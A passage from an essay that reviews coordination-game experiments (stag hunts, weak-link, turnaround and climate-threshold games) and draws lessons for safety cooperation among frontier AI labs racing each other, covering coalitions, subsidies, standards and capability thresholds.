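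A group may start low and stay low because its members are cautious, rather than because of its history. Al-Ubaydli (2011), in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past*, separated these two explanations by assigning histories at random. Groups of seven played two rounds of a stag hunt in which payoffs depended on the median choice, then split into groups of three for a final round. In some sessions all seven players were people. In the others, four were computers that always made the same choice, so chance decided whether the three people had a good or a bad history before they played the final round without the computers.

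When people had made their own history, all twelve groups repeated it, six with a good history and six with a bad one. When computers had produced the history by chance, all nine groups with a good history repeated it, but only three of the ten with a bad one did. Al-Ubaydli attributes part of the difference to attitudes toward risk, because players who were more comfortable with risk were more likely to choose the risky action in the first round. The players also knew that computers had caused the bad start, so they could infer little from it about the people they were now playing with.

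Frontier labs made their own history of racing, so it is closer to the bad histories that every group repeated. Each lab can learn something from it about its rivals' priorities as well as what happened last time.

### From coordination to temptation

A lab may also gain by defecting even when every other lab cooperates. Camerer and Knez tested whether a good record in a weak-link game would help people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Pairs first played five rounds of the weak-link game, and almost all of them settled on 7. The same pairs then played five rounds of a dilemma in which they again chose a number from 1 to 7. Both players earned $2.10 if both chose 7 and $1.50 if both chose 1. A player who chose 1 while the other chose 7 earned $2.70 and left the other with 90 cents.

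In the first round of the dilemma, 71% of these players chose 7. Among players with no weak-link experience, 15% chose 7 at the start of their first five-round dilemma and 30% at the start of their second. The earlier success had also changed expectations, since 20 of the 24 players predicted that their partner would choose 7. Cooperation was still at 67% in the fourth round but dropped to 38% in the fifth, when players no longer had future cooperation to protect.

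The effect nearly disappeared when the dilemma looked different. In another version, players chose 1, 2 or 3, with the same payoffs as 1, 4 and 7 in the game with seven choices. Half of the players with weak-link experience began by cooperating, compared with 42% of those starting their second dilemma of this kind, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from players expecting each other to keep choosing 7, rather than from general trust.

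Camerer and Knez also describe an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (1998), in which people played eight stag hunts and then a one-off dilemma. Those who had reached the efficient outcome in all eight cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had never reached it. But the people who succeeded in the stag hunts may have been more willing to cooperate to begin with, which is the weakness Al-Ubaydli identified. The comparison between weak-link and dilemma pairs doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided which game came first.

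If these results apply to companies, a record of joint testing before release should help labs agree on stricter joint testing. It would probably help them less in agreeing to limit computing power, which looks like a different game. The fall in the last round is also worrying, because a lab that believes it is about to win the race permanently has little reason to care what its rivals do afterwards. A good precedent may therefore fail when the labs most need it.

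### Raising the stakes in steps

A group with fixed membership can also start small by requiring little of its members at first. *One Step at a Time* (2020) tested this in a weak-link game in which each player either made the required contribution or did not. The required amount rose slowly in some groups, jumped from low to high in others, and was high from the beginning in the rest. In the final period, 61% of the gradual groups succeeded, against 33% and 17% in the other two treatments.

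Small stakes don't lower the belief threshold, but they reduce the loss from a failed attempt, and each success gives players more confidence before the stakes rise again. Even the first step may need to cost something, since rounds of free effort did not prevent a later collapse in the 1990 experiment.

The advantage faded when players joined new groups, which suggests that they had learned to trust particular people. Labs that started with a two-week delay for shared testing and worked up to two months might trust each other more by the end, but each new member would still have to earn that trust.

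### Admitting labs on condition

The students who joined Weber's groups had no record of their own, whereas a lab that applied to join a safety coalition probably would. *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*, by Salmon and Weber (2017), comes closer to that situation. They created an efficient group and an inefficient one, then let people move from the inefficient group to the efficient one. Some sessions had no restrictions on movement, some allowed one entrant per round, and some required entrants to pass an exam. Both restrictions helped the better group stay efficient, though for different reasons. An earlier version of the paper reports that the limits on entry changed incumbents' behavior more than entrants'. An admission rule may therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the applicants, because it gives existing members a reason not to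 lower their effort.

For labs, these experiments support starting with two or three that adopt a precaution requiring a meaningful sacrifice. This group would publish its compliance record, including any failures, because keeping test results private would repeat Weber's least successful treatment. It would admit other labs one at a time, and an applicant could qualify by meeting the standard alone for a while. After each admission, the group would wait until every member was complying again before considering another applicant.

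Whether anyone would apply to join depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a convincing record of cooperation is a reason to join. But in the original dilemma between the two labs, it makes cheating more profitable, because cutting safety gains a lab 14 against a careful rival and only 4 against a careless one. In that case, the core would need to offer members something outsiders can't get, or find someone who can penalize outsiders.

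### Practicing while others race

Weber's pairs practiced in isolation, so the ten waiting students couldn't lower a pair's minimum, take its earnings or start a race of their own. Labs outside a coalition, by contrast, can keep selling models and taking risks from the day it forms.

In a true weak-link game, outsiders choosing an effort of 1 would count toward the minimum and ruin the plan. Each member of a pair choosing 7 would lose 30 cents a round, instead of earning 30 cents by also choosing 1. Five rounds of practice would cost each of them $3.00 compared with choosing 1, and earning that back would take five rounds of full cooperation by everyone.

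The core has more to gain if each lab's accidents are independent. If each careless lab again has a 40% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident falls from 87% to 64% when two of four careless labs become careful. All four labs benefit, including the two that sacrificed nothing and may have gained customers.

When the danger comes from the most capable model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a core that includes all the leading labs can practice until another lab catches up, but that may not be enough time. If each round is one major release, and the core makes one every three months, the fourth lab would join after eight or nine rounds, which is at least two years. A faster schedule is possible, but the experiments suggest it would be riskier.

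The members of the core would also be former rivals. Weber's pairs began with no history, and most reached an effort of 7 within a few rounds. Two frontier labs that form a core have already watched each other cut testing time and bring releases forward, and their staff may judge a new promise by that record. Weber notes that the growth experiment offers no prescription for a large group already coordinated on an inefficient equilibrium.

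## Moving a group out of a bad equilibrium

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) studied groups already stuck at low effort, the point where Weber's experiment stopped. Each group was a "firm" of four students who stayed together for 30 rounds. In every round, each student chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, at a cost of 5 experimental pesetas an hour (500 pesetas were worth a dollar or a euro). Each received a flat wage of 200 pesetas, plus a bonus for every hour worked by the student who worked least.

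For the first ten rounds, the bonus was 6 pesetas. An hour that all four worked therefore earned each of them 1 peseta after costs, but anyone who worked an hour that the others didn't match lost 5. By round ten, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

### Raising the bonus

In round 11, the experimenters raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 pesetas in 48 firms and left it at 6 in the other 10. Everyone working zero hours was still an equilibrium at every bonus. At a bonus of 6, a student had to be 94% sure that each of the three others would also work more than zero hours to expect a gain from doing so. The required certainty fell to 85% at a bonus of 8, 79% at 10 and 71% at 14. By the *a*/*b* rule, effort in a group of four should drift downward at any bonus below 20.

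Many firms recovered anyway. Of the 48 that got a raise, 38 had a minimum of zero hours in round ten. By round 20, all four students were working 40 hours in 15 of those 38, 11 still had a minimum of zero, and the other 12 had partly recovered. As with the stable pairs in the 1990 experiment, people who kept playing together did better than the *a*/*b* rule predicted.

The pause before round 11 was not enough by itself to move firms out of the bad equilibrium. In the ten firms that kept the old bonus, average effort rose from 9 hours to 16 after the pause but fell back within five rounds, and the average minimum effort barely changed.

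A larger increase in the bonus didn't work better. Eight of the 14 failing firms that got a bonus of 8 or 10 reached full effort, compared with seven of the 24 that got a bonus of 14. The published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006), also reports that large increases had no more impact than small ones. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) suggests that people on the highest bonus may have been satisfied with what they already earned, though the experiment didn't test this.

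The raise seems to have worked mainly as a signal. Students in a failing firm could see from the payoff table that they would all earn more if everyone worked 40 hours, but they had no obvious moment to move together. The raise gave them one because it reached everyone at the same time.

### Leaders and followers

In round 11, almost everyone in the failing firms raised their effort, but many only by 10 or 20 hours. What happened next depended on how many students were "strong responders," Brandts and Cooper's term for those who raised their effort by at least 20 hours.

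| Strong responders in round 11 | Firms | Average minimum effort in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 hours |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 hours |
| 4 | 5 | 30.0 hours |

The number of students who raised their effort at all did not predict recovery, and neither did the firm's minimum in round 11. The pattern in the table just misses significance at the 5% level. It may partly reflect the kind of people in each firm, since nobody assigned students to lead.

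Leaders needed other students to follow them. Students who still worked zero hours in round 11 worked an average of 14 hours in round 12, after seeing what the others had done. Brandts and Cooper simulated the experiment with a standard model of learning, in which players repeat choices that have worked well for them. Effort in the simulated firms rose slightly in round 11 and then collapsed, because players who had learned to choose low effort kept choosing it. Brandts and Cooper conjecture that real students worked out what the leaders were trying to do and decided to help.

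That requires players to see the leaders' effort. After each round, the students saw all four effort levels, without names. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that recoveries were much rarer when players could see only the lowest effort level. When a lab doubles its safety testing in private, its rivals are in that position, since they observe only the next accident or careless release.

Waiting made recovery somewhat harder. In the ten firms whose bonus stayed at 6 until round 21, a raise to 14 produced about the same initial jump, but the leaders gave up sooner when others didn't follow. The evidence for a lasting difference is weak, because the difference is significant only in the less conservative statistical tests.

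### When the reward ends

After ten rounds at a bonus of 14, the experimenters cut the bonus in some firms. In firms where it dropped to 10, the average minimum was higher after the cut than before. In firms where it went back to 6, the average minimum fell sharply but stayed above its original level.

Ten firms went back to 6, and eight of them had a minimum above zero at the time. Two of the eight were at full effort and stayed there. In the other six, at least one student immediately dropped below the old minimum. Two of these six recovered because the remaining students kept their effort up until the others returned. In the other four, someone else responded by cutting effort too, and the firm fell to a lower level. A coalition of labs might survive a first defection in the same way, but only if the other members can keep cooperating until the defector returns.

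Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, got a more discouraging result. They also let groups fall to the inefficient equilibrium of a weak-link game, then introduced temporary flat rewards or penalties. These varied in whether their monetary value was substantial or nominal, and in whether they applied only to the efficient equilibrium or to several outcomes. All kinds improved coordination while in place, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome once the experimenters removed them.

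In both experiments, incentives lifted groups out of a bad equilibrium, but the results differ on whether groups stay out. One possible explanation is that Brandts and Cooper's firms never lost their bonus entirely. Even at 6, the bonus rewarded each extra hour that everyone worked, although four of the ten firms cut to that level still slid back. Another is that a group given an all-or-none reward may learn to aim for the reward and treat its end as a signal to stop. Neither explanation has direct support, and a government that wanted to stop paying would be unwise to count on the gains lasting.

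### Messages against money

A second study, *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), added a fifth student to each firm as manager. After ten rounds with a bonus of 6, the minimum effort was zero in 77 of 86 firms. From then on, the manager set the bonus each round, anywhere from 6 to 15. In some firms, the manager could also send free-form messages to all four employees, and in others the employees could also write back. Employees could not write to each other and saw only the firm's minimum effort, so they could not lead by example.

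More communication increased effort and managers' profits. The most effective types of message raised profits by over 30% on average, while raising the bonus lowered them slightly. In the published version, Brandts and Cooper (2007) keep the main conclusion that communication is the better tool for escaping a bad equilibrium.

Whether a higher bonus is worthwhile depends on who pays for it. A manager earned 100 pesetas, plus 60 minus four times the bonus for each hour of minimum effort. With everyone working 40 hours, the manager earned 1,540 pesetas at a bonus of 6 but only 260 at a bonus of 14, which was less than the 460 earned from ten hours of effort at the lower bonus. A higher bonus could therefore increase effort and still leave the manager with less money. A government that subsidized safety to prevent a disaster would not judge the subsidy by whether it recovered the cost.

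The best messages asked for a specific, high level of effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and told employees that they were being paid well. The claim about pay did not have to be true for the message to work. Elaborate plans covering several rounds did no better than these simple messages. When employees could write back, they helped most by advising the manager on how to approach the others.

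A manager's message differs from a promise between players because the manager gains when everyone's effort is high but doesn't choose an effort level. A regulator or an industry body could play that role for labs by asking them all to adopt one specific precaution on the same date. But a government that also wants its labs to win a race doesn't clearly gain from more caution, and the labs would know that.

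### Rivalry between groups

An outside rival can also give a group a reason to coordinate. *Coordination with Endogenous Contracts* (Cooper, Ioannou and Qi, 2017) lists competition between groups among the mechanisms known to improve coordination in weak-link games and stag hunts, citing an experiment by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002). Rivalry with China might similarly bring American labs together on safety, and rivalry with America might do the same for Chinese labs, though this evidence doesn't establish either.

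But the groups in that experiment competed on the same effort they needed to coordinate on, while countries in an AI race compete mainly on capability, which a lab may advance faster by cutting safety. Suppose both labs in the first stag hunt are in the same country, and each gets an extra 6 if that country beats a foreign rival.

| What wins the national contest | Both invest | Invest alone | Cut alone | Both cut |
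|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contest | 50 | 12 | 48 | 20 |
| Safety (both labs must invest) | 56 | 12 | 48 | 20 |
| Capability (at least one lab must cut) | 50 | 18 | 54 | 26 |

A contest over safety lowers the belief threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. A contest over capability with the same prize, or any prize above 2, turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab then does better by cutting even if the other invests. If the prize is above 30, both labs prefer mutual cutting to mutual investment, so they no longer have a coordination problem.

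National rivalry could still help where national and safety interests largely coincide. One such case is security against theft, which is a weak-link game because a foreign government that wants to steal an advanced model needs to break into only one of the labs that have one. Foreign customers might also avoid a country's models after an accident at any of its labs. Neither case gives labs a reason to slow down.

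### Selling the right to play

Groups may also coordinate better if players have to compete for a place in the game. In a 1993 experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil repeatedly auctioned the right to play a median-effort game. According to Cooper, Ioannou and Qi, winning bids rose to what a player would earn in the efficient equilibrium, and the winners then played that equilibrium.

Charging a high price to play can change what players expect of each other. With the 1990 weak-link payoffs, each player earns $1.10 if everyone chooses an effort of 5 and $1.20 if everyone chooses 6. Someone who pays $1.15 to play must expect the group to reach at least 6. Everyone who pays that price can infer this about the others, which makes high effort less risky. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

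Auctions also select optimists, who would have chosen high effort anyway. Cooper, Ioannou and Qi separated the two effects in a version of the turnaround game. After ten rounds at a bonus of 6, half of the players moved to a contract with a bonus of 10 and lower fixed pay. Assigning that contract by auction instead of at random almost doubled its benefit. In another version, the experimenters predicted who would have won the auction and gave those people the contract without telling them why. Based on this comparison, selection accounted for 73% of the auction's extra benefit.

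But players who didn't win the better contract did worse than under random assignment, and their losses offset almost all of the winners' gains. When the experimenters gave predicted optimists the low bonus and pessimists the high one, the optimists still worked harder. A voluntary safety program could similarly gather the most trusting labs together and leave the others with even less reason to be careful.

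The median game is also more forgiving than the weak-link game, where auctions have worked less well. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016), in *Bidding with money or action plans?*, auctioned places in a game with the 1990 payoffs. Players chose higher effort than when a lottery assigned the places, but they bid too much and lost money.

In another version, players bid with promised effort instead of money, and those who promised the most got the places. When the promises were binding, groups consistently reached the efficient equilibrium. A player who promised less than the others risked getting nothing, and the winners knew how much effort each of them would make. When winners could revise their promises afterwards, only some groups reached the efficient equilibrium.

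### Subsidies, contracts and minimum standards

A temporary subsidy for safety is most likely to have a lasting effect if mutual investment would be an equilibrium without it. In the original dilemma between the two labs, cutting safety would become profitable again as soon as the payments stopped. Even in a stag hunt, an announced end date could be a problem, because labs that knew when the subsidy would expire could prepare to race. The students in Brandts and Cooper's experiment did not know that their bonus would fall until it did.

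Paying individual labs is also cheaper than paying the group, if someone can verify what each lab does. In the first stag hunt, a reward that each lab gets only if both invest, like the national prize for safety, has to be worth 6 to lower the belief threshold to 0.5. A subsidy to any lab that invests works like the penalty for breaking a pledge, so a subsidy of 3 lowers the threshold to 0.5 and a subsidy of 8 removes the need for trust. No group reward can remove that need, because a lab that invests alone still gets 12 when it could have had 20. Group rewards make more sense when an outsider can observe only the overall result.

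Sherstyuk and colleagues' results support awarding government contracts based on labs' binding safety proposals rather than on price. A government could offer contracts to the three labs that commit to the most demanding tests, and cancel the contract of any lab that fails to carry them out. Money bids would work less well because they indicate trust in the other players only if the winners earn most by coordinating, and in an AI race the highest bidder might be the lab most confident of winning alone. In one respect, coordination was also easier in the experiment than it would be in the real market, because losing bidders left the game, whereas a lab that loses a government contract can keep developing and selling models.

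A minimum standard works differently, by ruling out the worst equilibria. With the 1990 payoffs, forbidding effort below 4 raises the worst stable outcome from 70 cents each to $1.00. It does not make the best outcome easier to reach, because a player who aims for 7 still needs to be at least 50% sure that everyone else will too. That player now risks 30 cents to gain 30, instead of risking 60 to gain 60.

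A weak standard can even reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment and brings the product to market, and the two share the revenue.

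Regulation can backfire in this model. In an invented example, the developer brings safety to 6 without regulation, and the specialist raises it to 10. The developer doesn't stop at 3 because the specialist would then raise safety only to 7, and the less safe product would bring in less revenue. But if the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 9, the developer can stop at 3 and leave the specialist to do the rest, so the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

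Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof allows safety work to make performance more expensive, but only up to a limit. The standard has to be no higher than the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. The effect can occur when the standard covers both companies or only the specialist, but not when it covers only the developer.

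Well-chosen standards for both companies can increase safety and make both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. Players in a stag hunt lack that assurance, which here comes from strict penalties rather than trust. The model has one developer and no rival labs, so it doesn't show that a common standard would stop a race. It does suggest that if a law puts the main duty on companies that build applications, frontier labs may leave more of the safety work to them. If standards are too strict, one of the companies in the model abandons the product.

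## Experiments with an uncertain threshold for catastrophe

Any safety standard has to specify how much precaution is enough, but frontier AI labs don't know how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, or how much precaution would prevent one. In the weak-link experiments, players always knew what each level of effort would earn. Most experiments that withhold this information come from research on climate treaties, where governments have to stay below a danger point they can't locate.

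### A known threshold and an uncertain one

In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which groups of ten students in Germany tried to avoid a simulated catastrophe. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes its rules. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every student in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every student lost €15.

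The cheap chips added up to 100, so a group could reach 150 only if some students also gave expensive ones. If every student gave 15 chips, each earned €12.50. If nobody gave any, each lost €4, which came out of a separate €20 fund.

Each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips before contributing. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The students played five practice rounds in changing groups before making their one real choice.

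Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, and the average group gave 151 chips. Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized wheel picked it after they had chosen how many to give. These groups gave an average of 77 chips. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the catastrophe, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it. If every student had given all 20 chips, each would have earned €10 for certain. Instead, the average student had to draw on the €20 fund.

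The 2012 experiment also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss. According to *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), this uncertainty did not affect cooperation, which collapsed only when the threshold's location was uncertain.

### Why the last chip stops mattering

Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone plans to give 15 chips. A student who keeps one expensive chip saves 95 cents (the €1 price minus the 5 cents it would have paid back) but brings on a loss of €15. Even a student who gives nothing saves only €5.25. Each student therefore does best by contributing as long as the others do, which makes this a coordination game, and the bad equilibrium is the one where nobody contributes.

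With the same numbers, a student who cares about average earnings will contribute as long as the expected loss exceeds €5.25, so uncertainty about the exact size of the loss needn't matter. But this assumes that all the students share the same uncertainty. The two labs in the earlier example did not, and one optimistic lab was enough to make both cut safety.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone plans to give all 20 chips. A student who keeps one expensive chip still saves 95 cents, but the chance of catastrophe rises by only one percentage point, which costs the student 15 cents on average. The student therefore gains by keeping that chip, and by keeping the next expensive one too. The group loses, because each chip would have been worth 20 cents to each of ten students, or €2 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for everyone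 to contribute nothing.

Full contribution is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a unit of effort. Here that limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action* tested this dividing line by adding three narrower ranges, with ten new groups for each. The table combines them with the two treatments from 2012. The second column gives the expected cost to a student of holding back one chip when the group is at the top of the range. Full contribution is an equilibrium only if this cost exceeds 95 cents.

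| Possible thresholds | Expected cost of holding back a chip | Average group contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77 | 18% |

When the threshold range was 145 to 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance. When it was 140 to 160, no group had any chance of avoiding it. Eliminating the risk with the wider range would have taken an average of only half a chip more per student, so the larger contribution can't explain the difference.

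Pledges grew as they became less reliable. The average pledge rose from 14.7 chips when the threshold was known to 15.8 at the widest range, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, 71% of the students who had faced the known threshold said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would do or to create trust. At the widest range, 66% said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. Aumann worried about this motive, though in his example a player whose promise was believed had an incentive to keep it.

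When pledges in a group with a known threshold added up to less than 150, students tried to close the gap by giving more than they had pledged. They wanted to reach the threshold, so it helped to know that pledges fell short. In groups with a wide range of possible thresholds, whether students kept their word was not clearly related to how much the group had pledged.

The possibility of a catastrophe raised contributions by more than half even when the threshold was uncertain, though not by enough to prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version without any catastrophe, in which chips produced only the 5-cent benefits. Groups in that version gave an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 under the uncertain threshold. Theory predicts zero contributions in both cases.

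Uncertainty does not always reduce effort. Barrett and Dannenberg list 12 earlier experiments, most of them with five players and none with communication. Most found that uncertainty made people contribute less or take more from a shared resource, though often only when the uncertainty was large. One found the opposite when the average threshold was low.

The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe had cost each student €95 instead of €15, full contribution would have been an equilibrium even with the range of 100 to 200. A lab that expects a catastrophe to destroy it can therefore have reason to cooperate under much greater uncertainty about the threshold than a lab that expects only one bad year. Nobody has good enough estimates of the loss, the cost of restraint and the width of the range to say which side of the line real labs are on.

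### Ten rounds instead of one

Unlike the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, labs can watch each other and adjust. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) used a ten-round game based on a design by Milinski and colleagues (2008). Each of six players began with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold after ten rounds, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

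Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from €0 to €240. A third set of groups knew only the range, because another student had secretly decided how likely each value would be. Economists call this ambiguity. It is closest to the labs' situation, since there is no agreed probability distribution for the point at which AI becomes catastrophic.

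Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the first two versions in Australia, with dollars instead of euros. They also surprised some groups at the start of round six with the news that the range had narrowed. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated the chances in the last column from what the groups gave.

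| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg and colleagues | Exactly 120 | 121 | 100% |
| | 0–240, equal odds | 101 | 42% |
| | 0–240, unknown odds | 83 | – |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Exactly 120 | 119 | 90% |
| | 0–240, equal odds | 101 | 42% |
| | 0–240, narrowed to 84–156 | 109 | 38% |
| | 0–240, narrowed to 108–132 | 124 | 61% |

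Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-shot chip game. Repetition may have helped, but the ranges of possible thresholds also differed. In the chip game, the first 100 chips did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while in the ten-round game every contribution reduced it. Groups that knew the odds contributed an average of €101, close to the €100 total that maximized their expected earnings, since preventing the catastrophe for certain would have taken all their money. That average is far above the €40 or less that self-interested players would give, so it is hard to call it a failure of cooperation.

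Ambiguity seems to reduce contributions, but the evidence is weak. Groups that didn't know the odds gave €18 less on average than those that did, and their totals ranged from €26 to €118. Each version had ten groups, and the difference is not statistically significant after accounting for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions.

First-round contributions predicted later contributions better than proposals did. All three sets of groups first proposed similar totals, averaging €122 to €124. Under ambiguity, a group's contributions in rounds two to ten had a correlation of 0.24 with its average proposal and 0.78 with its first-round contribution. The group that ended at €26 had given €6 in the first round, and the one that ended at €118 had given €14. Dannenberg and colleagues argue that early contributions were credible because they cost money. But groups with more cooperative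 members would also have given more in every round, so the correlation doesn't prove that generous early contributions led to later ones. The players' own explanations fit the credibility argument better, since 40% of those facing ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, the warning that gave a narrower range for the threshold raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level in groups that had known the threshold from the start. The warning with the wider range had no clear effect. Even after the narrower warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range, which left about a 50% chance of catastrophe. If each player had given $22 instead of $20, the group would have been safe, and each player would have kept $18 instead of an expected $11.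 Only two of the ten groups gave that much.

Narrowing the range of possible thresholds did not remove the free-riding problem, but moved it to the final safety margin, the last $2 of each player's contribution. If everyone else in the group gave $22, a player who gave $20 would have raised the risk of catastrophe by about eight percentage points, but could have expected to keep $18.50 instead of $18.

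### Smaller losses and unequal players

A known threshold doesn't guarantee success if missing it isn't very costly. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used a similar ten-round game with a known target of €120, but a group that missed it had only a 50% chance of losing its remaining money. The computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. After that, students who shared the cost equally would each keep €20 if they reached the target, while students who gave nothing more would each keep €17 on average.

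With so little to gain, five of ten groups succeeded, and seven of ten did when players could make nonbinding pledges. By comparison, all ten of Dannenberg and colleagues' groups succeeded when missing the same target would have left them with €4 each instead of €20.

In other groups, the computer made half of the players contribute €12 each in the first three rounds and the other half nothing, leaving the second half richer. Only two of the ten unequal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with six of the ten with pledges. Richer players in successful groups gave more from the first round in which they could choose their contributions, €3.17 on average against €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90% of the poorer players agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62% of the richer players did.

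Rival labs are also unequal in money, computing power and how much they have already spent on safety. These results suggest that a lab that has spent little so far may have to do more than its equal share early on before others will follow. They also suggest that such a lab will find this less fair than its rivals do.

### Capability thresholds as agreed lines

Several labs promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. People choose these thresholds, so they may not be the point where catastrophe begins, and a lab that crosses one won't necessarily cause harm.

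In a hypothetical example, two labs have reached capability level 100. Each would lose 50 in a disaster, and a lab that moves one step ahead gains 2 before its rival catches up. If both know that disaster strikes as soon as either passes 100, neither moves, because the loss of 50 would outweigh the gain of 2.

Suppose instead that the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 150. The first step carries a 2% risk, an average loss of 1 for the lab, so it is worth taking. The rival can then catch up without adding any risk, because the leader has already tested that level. Each step they survive narrows the range above them where the danger point could be, so the next step is riskier. Labs that look only one step ahead stop at level 125, because another step would carry a 4% risk and an average loss of 2, but by then they have already taken a 50% total risk of disaster.

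If the two labs only announce that they will stop at 100, a lab that crosses that line still gains 2 and loses 1. The experiments also give reason to doubt that an announced line would hold, because the groups in them had agreed targets too. At the widest range, Barrett and Dannenberg's students proposed an average target of 166 chips and gave 77. Hurlstone and colleagues told players that the average proposal would be the group's agreed target, and groups facing a wide range still missed it.

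Publicly reviewing pledges may not help much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, found that a review process was more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions, and that any increase in contributions was relatively small. Regular public review might similarly lead AI labs to improve their stated commitments without doing much more for safety.

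### What could make a line hold

A line can restore coordination if crossing it brings a penalty that doesn't depend on where the real danger point is. The penalty can be much smaller than the catastrophe, since it only has to exceed the difference between what a lab gains by crossing and what it already expects to lose. In the example with levels 100 to 150, any certain penalty above 1 deters the first step, although a disaster would bring a loss of 50. In the chip game with the widest range, a fine of just over 80 cents for each missing chip would make full contribution an equilibrium. With the narrower range of 140 to 160, just over 20 cents would be enough, so better knowledge of the danger point reduces the penalty needed.

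The penalty could come from a regulator, customers or the other lab. If the rival noticed the step and matched it in less than half the usual time, the lead would earn less than 1 and no longer be worth the risk. An agreed line makes a fast response easier because both labs know in advance which move calls for one. Without that line, a lab that sees its rival advance has to judge whether the rival is racing or making ordinary progress.

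Barrett and Dannenberg also look to enforcement, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. But *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) shows in theory that when countries decide individually whether to link trade to a global public good, the best case is a coordination game in which they may still reach the bad equilibrium. An earlier experimental paper, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), found that linking the two could help or hurt, depending on how much players gained from cooperating on each. Labs that threatened to exclude a rule-breaker from joint safety work could similarly lose the joint work without stopping the race.

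The line also has to be low enough to reduce the risk. In the example, a line at level 125 would achieve nothing, since the labs would have stopped there anyway. Yet 125 is the middle of the range, and most of Hurlstone and colleagues' groups aimed for the middle of their range after the narrow warning. A line at 110 would cut the risk from 50% to 20%, and only a line at 100 would remove it. Labs that negotiate a capability threshold may agree most easily on a number in the middle of the range that looks like a fair compromise but is still dangerous.

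Several lines could be easier to keep than one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups that had to reach an intermediate target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one. But contributions dropped sharply after the halfway point, and players knew both targets exactly.

Finally, under an agreed line, labs are uncertain about their models' levels instead of where the danger begins. Suppose tests can misjudge a model's level by up to five steps in either direction, with every error equally likely. Going one step past 100 then raises the chance of failing the test by only ten percentage points, so the penalty for failing has to exceed 10 instead of 1. Free-riding returns because a single step, like a single chip in the chip game, makes little difference to the outcome. Precise tests therefore matter even if the line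 is arbitrary.

Real danger may not have a sharp threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, show in theory that how risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. If AI risk climbs gradually with capability, each lab's next step will always look small, and labs would need a rule with penalties even if they knew the exact risk at every level.

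## Experiments that put people and language models in an AI race

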